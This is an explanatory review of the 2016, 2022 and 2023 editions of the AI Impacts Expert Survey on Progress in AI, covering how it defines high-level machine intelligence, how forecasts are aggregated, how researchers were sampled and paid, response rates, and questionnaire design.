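# The Expert Survey on Progress in AI: the 2016, 2022 and 2023 editions

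## The three surveys and the terms needed to read them

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which AI researchers forecast when machines will outperform humans and what will follow if they do. AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, has published three editions, run in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It invited people who had recently published at leading machine learning venues, and 352 responded in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

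"High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken together, respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

Katja Grace, who has led every edition, also ran a 2024 edition. In October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the 2024 results were coming soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of forecasting methods, still cites the 2047 date.

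### Who ran the surveys and who paid

Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014 to answer "decision relevant questions" about the future of AI. By its own account, it grew out of an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes by structured argument and later narrowed its focus to AI risk. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In October 2023, when it ran its largest survey, its website listed four full-time staff, so it needed collaborators for a project of that size.

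Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the 2016 survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Yale's political science department. Respondents filled it in between 3 May and 28 June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) first reported the results as a preprint. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) published the paper in July 2018, in a special track on AI and society, with "Viewpoint" added to the title.

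Zhang and others ran a follow-up to the 2016 survey in 2019, but they reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so much of their data is not comparable with the series. Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the next edition from 12 June to 3 August 2022, using the 2016 wording with few changes. AI Impacts published the first results on 4 August on a web page, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

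The 2023 survey ran from 5 to 24 October, but most respondents had only nine days to answer. The first announcement emails went out on 5 October. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a pilot group could start on 11 October and everyone else on 15 October. The team had grown to include Julia Fabienne Sandkühler, a psychologist at the University of Bonn, and Jan Brauner, a computer scientist at Oxford. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) was out as a preprint by early January. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, followed under the same title in October 2025. It reported the 2022 and 2023 surveys together, so the 2022 results took three years to appear in a journal. Grace defends early release on the grounds that journals are slow and costly, and that survey results about AI become less interesting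 with age.

Philanthropies funded the surveys, and most of them also fund work on AI risk. For 2016 the authors thanked the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology) and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, encouraged the 2022 survey, and AI Impacts expected it to pay until the exchange went bankrupt. The 2025 journal paper lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as its funders. Both have also supported AI Impacts itself, contributing over $180,000 and over $450,000 respectively by July 2022, according to the *AI Impacts* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Impacts* page lists a smaller grant of $49,310 for the group's general work.

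Grace, one of the organisers, thinks it unlikely that funders with views about AI risk biased the results. Grace says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and much of what the group raised for the survey went directly to respondents in $50 payments, meant to attract people who would otherwise not take part. An organiser's account of the organisers' own motives can't settle the question, but outsiders have better ways to check. The team publicly registered the 2023 survey and its analysis plan, and posted the questions and anonymised answers online, so anyone can recompute the forecast dates.

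### What HLMI and FAOL mean

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Under the full definition, respondents should also ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is itself an advantage, such as getting a seat on a jury, and "think feasibility, not adoption".

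This standard is demanding because "every task" means that a single exception, perhaps rewiring an old house, is enough for HLMI not to have arrived. A machine that equals the best surgeon but costs more per operation also falls short. The two instructions make the standard easier to meet by excluding obstacles unrelated to what machines can do. HLMI arrives when machines that meet the standard are possible, even if hospitals refuse to buy them and regulators keep them off the roads. A 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 is therefore not a forecast of mass unemployment by that year.

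The HLMI definition leaves "feasible" unexplained, so respondents had to decide for themselves how close to a finished machine counted as feasible. For the narrow tasks elsewhere in the survey, such as folding laundry, the authors defined a task as feasible if a top lab could get a machine to do it in under a year, should it decide to try.

A smaller group of respondents got a different question, about "full automation of labor" (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is reached when all occupations are fully automatable. The instructions about human advantage and feasibility apply here too.

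High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) have similar definitions. If anything, FAOL should come first, because the jobs people hold cover only some of the tasks people can do. Yet in every edition respondents have put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI. In 2023 they gave FAOL a 50% chance of arriving by 2116.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so its 2047 date is conditional on that assumption. A respondent who feared that a world war could stop research for decades had to set that fear aside when dating HLMI, but could count it when dating FAOL. Other things equal, the assumption makes the HLMI date earlier. In the 2025 paper, Grace and colleagues mention it as one possible source of the gap between the two dates, but say they do not know the cause.

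In the main text of the 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues quoted only the first condition of the HLMI definition and left out the instructions about juries and adoption. Someone who knows the 2016 survey only from that text could reasonably take 2061 as the year by which machines will have displaced human workers, although respondents were told to disregard whether machines would be adopted.

### Why the definition is stricter than its predecessor

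The term HLMI is older than the series. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, coined it for a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013 and answered by 170 people from four groups. They wanted a phrase without the associations of "artificial general intelligence" or "human-level" AI, and a test based on behaviour. They defined HLMI as a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

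Parts of the wording were unclear. One expert replied that they could not say what a "typical human" was. Müller and Bostrom later thought that they should perhaps have specified "most". It could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people are in, and these differ when a few large occupations employ many people.

Grace and the 2016 team built on this definition and made it stricter. They changed "most professions" to every task and "at least as well" to better, and they also required the machine to be cheaper. In the 2017 paper, they said they wanted to capture what people usually mean by "human-level" or "general" AI, as opposed to systems that do one thing. On its page about the survey, AI Impacts added that it was also concerned that respondents to earlier surveys had taken HLMI to mean a fairly low level of performance.

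A harder target should produce later dates, and the dates in the 2016 survey were later. The median answer (the middle one when the answers are sorted) for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey and 2057 among the 2016 respondents who got the question in the same form. AI Impacts found the later date surprising after several years of quick progress in machine learning, but less so given the new definition. The seventeen-year gap is weak evidence about whether researchers had grown more cautious, because the surveys defined HLMI differently and asked different people. Müller and Bostrom's groups included participants in a philosophy conference and in conferences on artificial general intelligence. Both surveys made the same assumption of undisturbed science.

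The stricter wording leaves less room for a weak reading of HLMI, but the event it defines may come well after many of the changes that governments and workers care about. Machines that could do nine-tenths of all jobs would satisfy most readings of Müller and Bostrom's definition but not the stricter one.

### Probability curves and the 50% year

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for the arrival of HLMI, and the analysts fitted a curve to those points. The curve is a cumulative distribution, which gives, for each future year, the probability that the event has happened by then. The series usually presents its timing results in this form, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

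An imaginary respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The curve starts near zero, passes through or close to those points and never falls, because anything that has happened by 2045 has also happened by 2046. The chance that HLMI arrives between two dates is the difference between their probabilities, which is 40% for 2030 to 2045. The "50% year" is the year the curve reaches 50%, here 2045, and this respondent thinks HLMI is as likely as not to have arrived by then. It need not be the single most likely year, and it is not a deadline, since half of the probability falls after 2045, including a tenth after 2090.

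The headline dates come from the average of all the respondents' curves, which AI Impacts calls the aggregate forecast. In the 2023 survey, that average reached a 10% probability in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Quoting only 2047 leaves out how much probability the respondents placed on much earlier dates.

A 50% year of 2047 means that the researchers' average probability of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, not that half of them expected HLMI by then. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%. Their average is 50%, so their joint 50% year is 2040, although neither gives HLMI a 50% chance by that year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes 2047 as a median estimate, which is correct if it refers to the midpoint of the averaged curve but wrong if read as the middle respondent's answer.

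### Dates and distances

A forecast can be reported as a date or as a number of years from the survey. The survey questions used years, asking either how many years it would take to reach a given probability or how likely something was within a given number of years. Adding the years to the survey year gives the date. In the 2023 survey, the forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 24 years, or 2047, and for FAOL it was 93 years, or 2116. These year counts start from the survey, so in December 2026 the year 2047 is only 21 years away.

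Confusing the forecast date with the number of years until that date can make the same results look like different findings. From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for HLMI barely changed, moving from 2061 to 2059 on AI Impacts' page, or to 2060 in the 2025 journal paper. The number of years until HLMI fell from 45 to 37, and AI Impacts reported that the timeline had become about eight years shorter, but six years had passed between the surveys. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date moved to 2047, thirteen years earlier than the journal paper's 2060. Only about one year of the shortening between the 2022 and 2023 surveys was due to the passage of time.

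A forecast given as a number of years can also be misread when the starting year is missing. The abstract of the 2016 survey's paper gives a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans in all tasks "in 45 years", but doesn't say from when. Respondents were counting from 2016, which gives 2061. A reader who counts from the journal's publication in 2018 gets 2063, and that two-year error is larger than the change in the forecast date between the first two surveys.

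## Choosing and recruiting the researchers

Every forecast date in the series is an average of respondents' answers, so it depends on whom AI Impacts invited and who replied. In all three editions, anyone who had published at certain leading venues in the previous calendar year was eligible for an invitation, whatever their rank, employer or opinions about AI.

### The lists of authors

A sampling frame is the list from which a survey's organisers draw the people they invite. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues used a frame of everyone who had published in 2015 at either of two major machine learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They contacted 1,634 authors.

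The 2022 survey drew on half of the researchers who published at the same two conferences in 2021. Another team was surveying the same population, so AI Impacts split the researchers at random between the two projects and emailed everyone in its half whose address it could find, about 4,271 people. A random half represents the field as well as the full list would, but the smaller sample leaves more room for chance variation.

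Half the authors came to about 4,271 reachable people, so the full list would have had around 8,500, five times as many as in 2016. Even if everyone invited in 2016 had still been publishing at these conferences, they would have made up less than a fifth of that list. A change in the forecast between the two editions could therefore reflect new people entering the field as well as researchers changing their minds. To separate the two, AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or Zhang's 2019 follow-up and asked them the same questions they had answered before. The 2025 paper gives no results from this panel.

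For the 2023 survey, the team invited everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six venues: NeurIPS and ICML, which it had used before, plus the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) and two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. This partly met an objection that Grace and colleagues had raised against their own 2016 survey, that NIPS and ICML authors represent machine learning but not AI as a whole. They had answered it by citing a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which put an almost identical HLMI question to a wider group. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among Walsh's AI experts and 2065 among the roboticists, compared with 2057 in the 2016 survey. The similarity suggests that the narrower sample did not greatly skew the HLMI dates, though the 2016 team acknowledged that the groups might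 still differ on other topics.

The new venues account for only part of the growth in the sample. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML. That is about 1,600 people, more than double the whole 2022 sample. The remaining participants gave almost the same HLMI forecast as the NeurIPS and ICML authors.

Inviting recent authors rather than eminent ones gives the organisers a public, mechanical rule, so they can't favour people whose views they like. An outsider could rebuild most of the list from conference proceedings. The rule also selects people who know current methods first-hand.

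One accepted paper is enough to qualify, and everyone's answers count equally. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, is among the respondents who agreed to be named in the 2024 preprint, and his forecast has the same weight as a doctoral student's. The typical respondent is closer to the student in experience, since the median time respondents had worked in their area of AI was five years in 2023. The survey also leaves out company researchers who don't publish and people who specialise in forecasting rather than in AI. The results are best read as the opinion of the publishing research community, and they don't show what the heads of AI companies expect.

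### How many people answered

The response rate fell with each edition while the number of responses rose.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | Random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | Authors at six venues in 2022 |
| People contacted | 1,634 | About 4,271 | 20,066 (18,459 working addresses) |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
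| Published response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Respondents who finished | Not reported | 536 (73%) | 2,650 (95%) |

For the 2023 survey, the team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them (92%). Of those addresses, 1,607 bounced or failed, leaving 18,459 that worked. The team received 2,778 responses, so the response rate was 15.0% counting only working addresses, 13.8% counting all addresses and 12.7% counting all names.

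The 15.0% figure is the best measure of how willing people were to take part, because someone whose invitation bounced never had the chance to refuse. The 12.7% figure better measures how much of the intended population the results cover. The bounces may also not have been random. University addresses often lapse when people graduate or change jobs, so bounced emails may have excluded more junior and mobile researchers than settled ones.

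AI Impacts does not say whether the 4,271 people contacted in 2022 include those whose emails bounced. If they do, the comparable response rate for 2023 is 13.8%, and the drop from 17% in 2022 is somewhat larger than the difference between the published rates.

In 2023, AI Impacts counted anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, and the 738 responses in 2022 also include partial ones. Qualtrics, the survey software, labels some responses "finished", which seems to mean that the person reached the last question. Counting only finished responses reverses the order of the two editions, giving 2023 the higher response rate. The rate was 12.5% of those contacted in 2022, and 14.4% of working addresses, or 13.2% of all addresses, in 2023.

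The 2022 survey lost about a quarter of its respondents along the way, which matters most for the later questions. The question about the long-run effects of HLMI got 559 usable answers from 738 respondents in 2022, and 2,704 from 2,778 in 2023. On such questions, the 2022 results therefore also reflect who chose to keep answering, which is mostly not a problem in the 2023 results. The organisers don't explain why fewer people dropped out in 2023. They had changed the order and flow of the questions, and in 2022 people who had taken part in earlier surveys received a longer questionnaire, but neither has been shown to be the cause.

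In the 2023 survey, an average of 96% of the participants who saw a question answered it. The lowest rate was 90%, for the question about when the job of AI researcher could be automated.

Grace and colleagues consider 15% normal for a large survey of experts. They cite Michael Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. Two more recent surveys of AI researchers are closer comparisons. Zhang's 2019 follow-up got answers from 524 of 2,652 people (20%), and a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics got 327 from a target population of 6,323 (5%). By these standards AI Impacts did reasonably well. The results could still be biased, though, because 85% of the people with working addresses did not respond.

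### Invitations, reminders and payment

The 2016 emails mentioned neither the survey's content nor its goals, and the 2023 emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". This was meant to keep researchers' opinions from influencing whether they took part. An email announcing a survey about human extinction, for example, might attract researchers who worry about extinction and put off those who think the idea is silly.

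This worked only partly, because the 2023 emails linked to earlier editions and named some of the team, with their affiliations, so a curious recipient could quickly find out what sort of questions to expect. Others already knew because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, the earlier surveys had attracted a lot of public attention and many researchers had taken one.

Researchers who receive a vague email can also still drop out over the topic once they open the survey. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the 2016 questionnaire began with a consent page headed "2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI", where anyone put off by the subject could leave. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey answered nothing. Some were probably just busy, but others may have left because they disliked the topic, and the response count would not include them.

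The 2023 team also tried to reach researchers who had little interest in the subject. It announced the survey in advance, invited questions and discussed the concerns of those who wrote back. The main group got four reminders in the nine days it had to answer. Keen people tend to answer the first email, so reminders should bring in more of the less interested. The short window worked against this, because anyone who was travelling or had a deadline then could not respond later.

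Payment was the only part of the recruitment that AI Impacts tested by experiment. The team put the 20,066 addresses in random order, then offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. Because the groups were random, a clear difference in response could be attributed to the offer. Within four days, so many more people in the paid group had responded that the team extended the offer to everyone, including those it had first asked to answer for free.

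Grace and colleagues write that the paid group had "substantially higher response rates", but neither their preprint nor AI Impacts' page on the survey gives the two rates. They also report no comparison of the two groups' forecasts, which would have been more useful to readers because it could show whether payment changed the mix of opinions as well as the number of responses.

The team estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the $50 reward worked out to nearly $190 an hour. If all 2,778 respondents had claimed it, the total would have been about $139,000. People could choose a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to one of 15 charities, depending on their country. Some countries had only the donation option, which may have weakened the incentive.

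The argument for spending so much on payments is that money appeals to people whatever they think about AI. Grace and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Marinescu and others, which found that incentives can reduce bias in online reviews of employers. The argument is plausible, but payment can also bias the sample, because $50 is a stronger incentive for a doctoral student than for a well-paid engineer at a technology company.

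Grace and colleagues offered a "financial reward" in 2016 but did not state the amount, and AI Impacts mentions no payment in its account of the 2022 survey. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the difference in response and completion between editions is due to money.

### Who answered and who did not

After the 2016 survey, the organisers used academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar to compare respondents with a random sample of 399 authors who had not responded. This could show how the two groups' backgrounds differed, but not what the non-respondents thought about AI.

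Respondents were more junior than non-respondents. On average, 8.6 years had passed since they started their PhDs, against 11.1 years for non-respondents, and they had 2,741 citations against 4,528. Women made up 5% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents. All three differences are larger than chance would easily produce. Grace and colleagues call them "small", which understates the 40% gap in citations.

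Their better argument is that these characteristics had little to do with the forecasts. In the 2016 data, neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI. The region where a respondent had been an undergraduate strongly predicted it. Respondents from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, and those from North America within 74. Region was therefore the characteristic most able to distort the 2016 forecast, but respondents and non-respondents looked well matched on it. Asia was the undergraduate region of 31% of respondents and 34% of non-respondents, and North America of 25% and 22%, differences small enough to be chance.

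This comparison covers 406 respondents, although the paper reports only 352 responses to the survey. Grace and colleagues repeated both numbers in the 2018 journal version without explaining the difference.

For the 2023 survey, the team compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, again using public information. The largest gap was between industry and academia. Grace and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. In the 2024 preprint, they describe the 61% as a slightly different quantity, industry researchers' likelihood of responding relative to the base rate. Under either reading, between 9% and 10% of industry researchers responded, compared with 15% overall.

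Women were also under-represented, responding at 66% of the overall rate. Highly cited authors (1,000 or more citations) responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%. The statement in the 2025 paper's abstract that "most groups responded at similar rates" is generous given these gaps.

As in 2016, these gaps matter to the extent that the missing people would have answered differently. Region is the easiest gap to check, because respondents who had studied in Asia again expected HLMI sooner, this time by 11 years. They made up 39% of respondents to the HLMI question whose region is known. A proportionate sample would have had about 46%, if people in Asia and people educated there are much the same group. A rough correction would bring the combined HLMI date forward by less than a year.

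Citations probably matter little as well, since HLMI forecasts did not differ significantly between more and less cited respondents. But the comparison included only 229 people, which may be too few to detect a real difference of several years.

The shortage of industry researchers is more worrying. Researchers at companies that train the largest models may know of results that outsiders have not seen, and the sampling frame already excludes company researchers who don't publish. Grace and colleagues give no separate HLMI date for industry, and report only that most of the respondent characteristics they checked had no statistically significant association with answers about HLMI.

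The survey may also attract people with a special interest in the future of AI, so the 2023 team asked respondents how much they had thought about the subject before. Only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, compared with 8% in 2016, and only 10.3% had thought that much about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues conclude that people for whom the future of AI is "an ideological issue" can't have been a large proportion of respondents.

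That conclusion is reasonable if ideologues would choose the top answer on the scale, but many people with a serious interest chose a lower one. In 2023, 1,113 respondents had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about social impacts, nearly twice the 621 who had thought about them "a little" or "very little". The median estimate of the risk of human extinction or similar disempowerment was also higher among those who had thought more about the question (9%) than among those who had thought less (5%). Nobody asked the non-respondents how much they had thought about these issues, so it is unknown whether interested people were over-represented.

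All these comparisons can rule out a large bias from the characteristics measured, but not from anything else, a limit the 2016 team acknowledged. Suppose half of all authors expect HLMI within twenty years and half expect it later, and 20% of the first group respond but only 10% of the second. The overall response rate is then 15%, as in 2023, and two-thirds of the respondents expect HLMI within twenty years. If the two groups are alike in age, citations, gender, employer and country, comparing respondents with non-respondents on those characteristics will not reveal the bias.

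There is no evidence that the real sample was skewed like this, and the vague emails and the $50 payment were sensible ways to make it less likely. A more direct check would be to pay a random sample of non-respondents well to answer only the HLMI question. Grace and colleagues report no such follow-up for any edition.

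## Writing the questions and assigning them at random

Each researcher who took part saw only some of the questions. The full set would have taken far too long to answer, so the organisers divided it into blocks and randomly assigned some of them to each person. They also kept most of the 2016 wording, including at least one mistake, so that they could compare editions.

### What the questionnaire covers

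The 2016 form had seven numbered steps. In AI Impacts' printout, several blocks of questions share a number, apparently because each respondent got only one of them. The first step covered the timing of human-level AI. Most respondents estimated directly when HLMI would arrive, while the others estimated when a series of occupations could be automated and then when FAOL would arrive.

The second step was about an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems could speed up their own improvement by taking over research. Respondents estimated the chance that HLMI would dramatically speed up technological progress within two years, and within thirty. They also estimated the chance that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within the same periods after HLMI. Then they judged an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress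 could become more than ten times faster in under five years.

In the third step, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Three blocks shared the fourth step:

- **Inputs to progress.** Respondents imagined that the past decade had seen half as much research effort, funding, work on training data or progress in algorithms, and estimated how much less AI would have advanced. For hardware, they imagined that costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, about half as far on a logarithmic scale.
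- **Past progress.** Respondents named the AI area they had worked in longest and estimated how far it had moved towards human-level ability since they started. This yields a rough forecast without asking for one. If an area has come 40% of the way in ten years, the other 60% would take fifteen more at the same pace. Respondents also reported whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time there.
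- **Other people's views.** Respondents compared their HLMI forecast with that of a typical AI researcher and judged how far concern about AI risk comes from misunderstanding the research.

The fifth step consisted of questions about narrow tasks, 32 of them in 2016, ranging from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The sixth was about safety, and again had two alternatives. Some respondents read an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, that a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal may do great damage in achieving it: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They rated how important and how hard this problem was, and how valuable it was to work on it now. Others said how much society should prioritise research on minimising AI's risks, compared with how much it does already.

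The last step covered the respondent's background and how much they had thought about these subjects. The reward was $250 to every tenth person, or about $25 per respondent on average. This amount appears in the closing message but not in the 2016 paper.

### One route through the 2023 survey

Suppose a doctoral student who published at ICLR in 2022 opens the survey in October 2023. A random draw with equal odds decides how she will give her forecasts. She is assigned the fixed-years framing, so throughout the survey she is given years and estimates the probabilities.

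The survey also randomly assigns her questions about HLMI rather than about the occupations and FAOL. Judging by the number of answers to each, she had about a 70% chance of getting the HLMI questions. She puts the chance of HLMI at 10% within 10 years, 35% within 20 and 70% within 40.

She then gets four of the 39 tasks in the 2023 edition, perhaps folding laundry, replicating a machine learning paper, composing a Top 40 song and matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for students. For each, she estimates the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

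Like everyone else, the student divides 100% among the five long-run outcomes. She also gets one of three questions about extinction. About half of the respondents gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A quarter gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause that outcome. She is in the remaining quarter, who got the first group's question with a 100-year limit added.

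For the safety step, she gets the question about research priorities instead of the one about Russell's argument. She is also randomly assigned a list of worrying scenarios to rate, but not the questions about the traits of future AI systems. She has entered 21 numbers by the time she reaches the background questions, whereas forecasting when AI could do each of the 39 tasks would alone have required 117.

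### The steps before full automation of labor

A colleague of hers who was assigned the occupation questions would make six forecasts in the first step, compared with the student's one. He reads the definition of a fully automatable occupation, then forecasts when machines could take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Next, he names an existing job that he expects to be among the last to become automatable, and forecasts when that will happen. He reads the definition of FAOL only after making these five forecasts, and then forecasts when it will happen.

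This sequence may push the FAOL date later. FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable, so he can't consistently give it an earlier date than the job he has just named as one of the hardest. The student wasn't asked to think of hard cases before she dated HLMI. In 2023 the largest group of suggested jobs was "Computer and Mathematical" occupations, with 91, the category closest to the respondents' own work.

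Grace and colleagues list the sequence among the possible causes of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. In the 2024 preprint, but not the journal version, they add two suggestions from testing the questions. People may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. They may also assume that FAOL requires employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

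Random assignment makes it unlikely that the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates comes from a difference between the people in the two groups. But each 2023 respondent dated only one of the two, so we can't tell whether someone who saw both definitions would have given closer dates. The organisers also report no version in which people dated FAOL without first being asked about the occupations, which would be the most direct test of whether that order affected their answers.

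### Why most questions have few answers

The organisers kept the survey short because long surveys discourage people. They estimated a median completion time of 12 minutes in 2016, and their later estimates were around 15 minutes for 2022 and 16 minutes for 2023. Random assignment kept the survey short even as the number of questions grew, but most questions went to a minority of respondents. In 2023 the team assigned larger shares of respondents to questions that it considered important or that would benefit more from a larger sample.

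| Question in 2023 | Answers | Share of the 2,778 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run value of HLMI | 2,704 | 97% |
| Timing of HLMI | 1,714 | 62% |
| Worrying scenarios | 1,345 | 48% |
| Priority of safety research | 1,329 | 48% |
| Importance of Russell's problem | 1,322 | 48% |
| Extinction from AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 48% |
| Whether AI in 2028 will explain its decisions | 912 | 33% |
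| Timing of FAOL | 774 | 28% |
| Preferred pace of AI progress | 675 | 24% |
| Extinction from loss of control | 661 | 24% |
| Extinction within 100 years | 655 | 24% |
| Intelligence explosion argument | 299 | 11% |
| Each narrow task | About 250 | About 9% |

The 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rests on 1,714 usable answers, although 2,778 people took the survey. This does little harm to the estimate because the survey chose at random who got the question. Letting people choose which questions to answer could have biased the result.

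Most respondents in 2022 never saw the general extinction question or the one about loss of control, so only 149 of 738 answered the first and 162 the second. Mistaking these low counts for refusals to answer can make a result look weaker than it is. AI Impacts also points out that every respondent got a similar question about long-run outcomes, which uses extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome.

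Small groups make the results less precise. In the 2016 survey, each task received between 24 and 52 answers. Each group was also split between the two framings, including the 24 people who answered about beating the best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2. The larger 2023 sample largely solved this problem, but the design still limits comparisons between one person's answers to different tasks. If the tasks were drawn evenly, only about 22 people saw any given pair, too few to learn much about whether people who expect one early also expect the other early.

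### Two ways of asking for a date

For HLMI, the occupations and the tasks, half of the respondents got the fixed-years framing and half got the fixed-probabilities framing. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give the number of years until a milestone is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have arrived. Someone who thinks a milestone has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should write "20" beside 50% in this framing and "50%" beside 20 years in the fixed-years framing.

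Grace and colleagues used both framings because each had a precedent. Recent surveys about HLMI had fixed the probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting had fixed the years. Each person could answer only a few questions, so using both also gave the team different points on the probability curve. If people were perfectly consistent, the choice of framing would not matter.

People answer the two framings inconsistently, as the team had already seen in its pilot studies. In all three editions, the fixed-years framing produced later forecasts. There was no clear guidance in the research literature on which framing is more accurate, so the team weighted them equally. Using only one framing would have hidden the inconsistency and left that framing's bias in the dates. Averaging does not remove the bias, and if only one framing gives accurate answers, the average is worse than that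 framing alone.

Each person saw only one framing throughout, to avoid confusion. This also makes milestones easier to compare, because every date comes from the same mix of framings. But no one answered the same question both ways, so it's impossible to tell from the data how many people would have contradicted themselves.

In the fixed-years framing, respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years for the tasks and occupations, including FAOL, but for 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI. Grace and colleagues explain that the 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, which they kept for consistency. This is another difference between the HLMI and FAOL questions, but it can't be the main reason for the gap between their predicted dates, because in 2016 the gap was also large among respondents who were given fixed probabilities instead of years. Their median answers for a 50% chance were 41 years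 for HLMI and 100 for FAOL.

The 2016 paper gives the fixed years as 10, 25 and 50, which matches none of the questions in the printout. AI Impacts warns that the printout probably contains typographic errors, but the 2022 questionnaire has the same years, and the 2025 paper confirms the 40 used for HLMI, so the 2016 paper's description is almost certainly wrong. Anyone who used it to refit the curves would place the middle answer at 25 years instead of 20, and the last HLMI answer at 50 years instead of 40.

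### What changed between editions

In 2022 AI Impacts added the two extinction questions that have no time limit. It also began asking respondents where they had studied as undergraduates, which the 2016 team had to look up.

Other changes in 2022 were small corrections for the passage of time. In 2016, respondents read that some Atari games "have posed problems" for a well-known game-playing system, which became "initially posed problems" in 2022. The 2016 hardware question stated that costs had fallen by a factor of 20 over "the last 10 years", which became "the last n years". This avoided a claim that might no longer have been true, but respondents now had to imagine a slowdown of unknown length.

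The 2023 edition had more additions. Seven new tasks brought the total to 39:

- solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics
- install the electrical wiring in a new house
- fine-tune an open-source language model, which means training it further to improve its performance
- find and patch a security flaw in widely used software
- replicate a published machine learning study
- carry out a new machine learning study and write the paper
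- build a website that can process payments

All seven new task descriptions require the machine to work without further human input. Most of the 2016 tasks instead set a level of performance, such as beating the best players or matching a typical person. The new tasks are also closer to whole pieces of paid work. Four of them concern machine learning or software security, where automation could affect AI development.

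The team also asked whether typical AI systems in 2028 would let users know the true reasons for the systems' choices, and how likely it was that at least some leading systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, such as taking actions to gain power. Other respondents chose the pace of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Others rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, such as the spread of false information and dangerous groups using AI to make weapons. The ratings are hard to interpret because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely, disastrous, or both.

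In 2023 AI Impacts kept the wording of the three intelligence explosion questions but asked no respondent more than one of them. The question about the AI research argument got 299 answers, down from 386 in 2022, although the 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents.

### Testing and registering the questions

The 2016 team developed its questions through interviews with machine learning researchers. For the 2023 additions, AI Impacts held several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others, revising the questions as it went. Such interviews can reveal unintended readings of a question that numerical answers alone can't. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also included optional boxes where people could explain how they had interpreted a question or what had influenced their answer. In 2016, most of these boxes went to small random groups of respondents.

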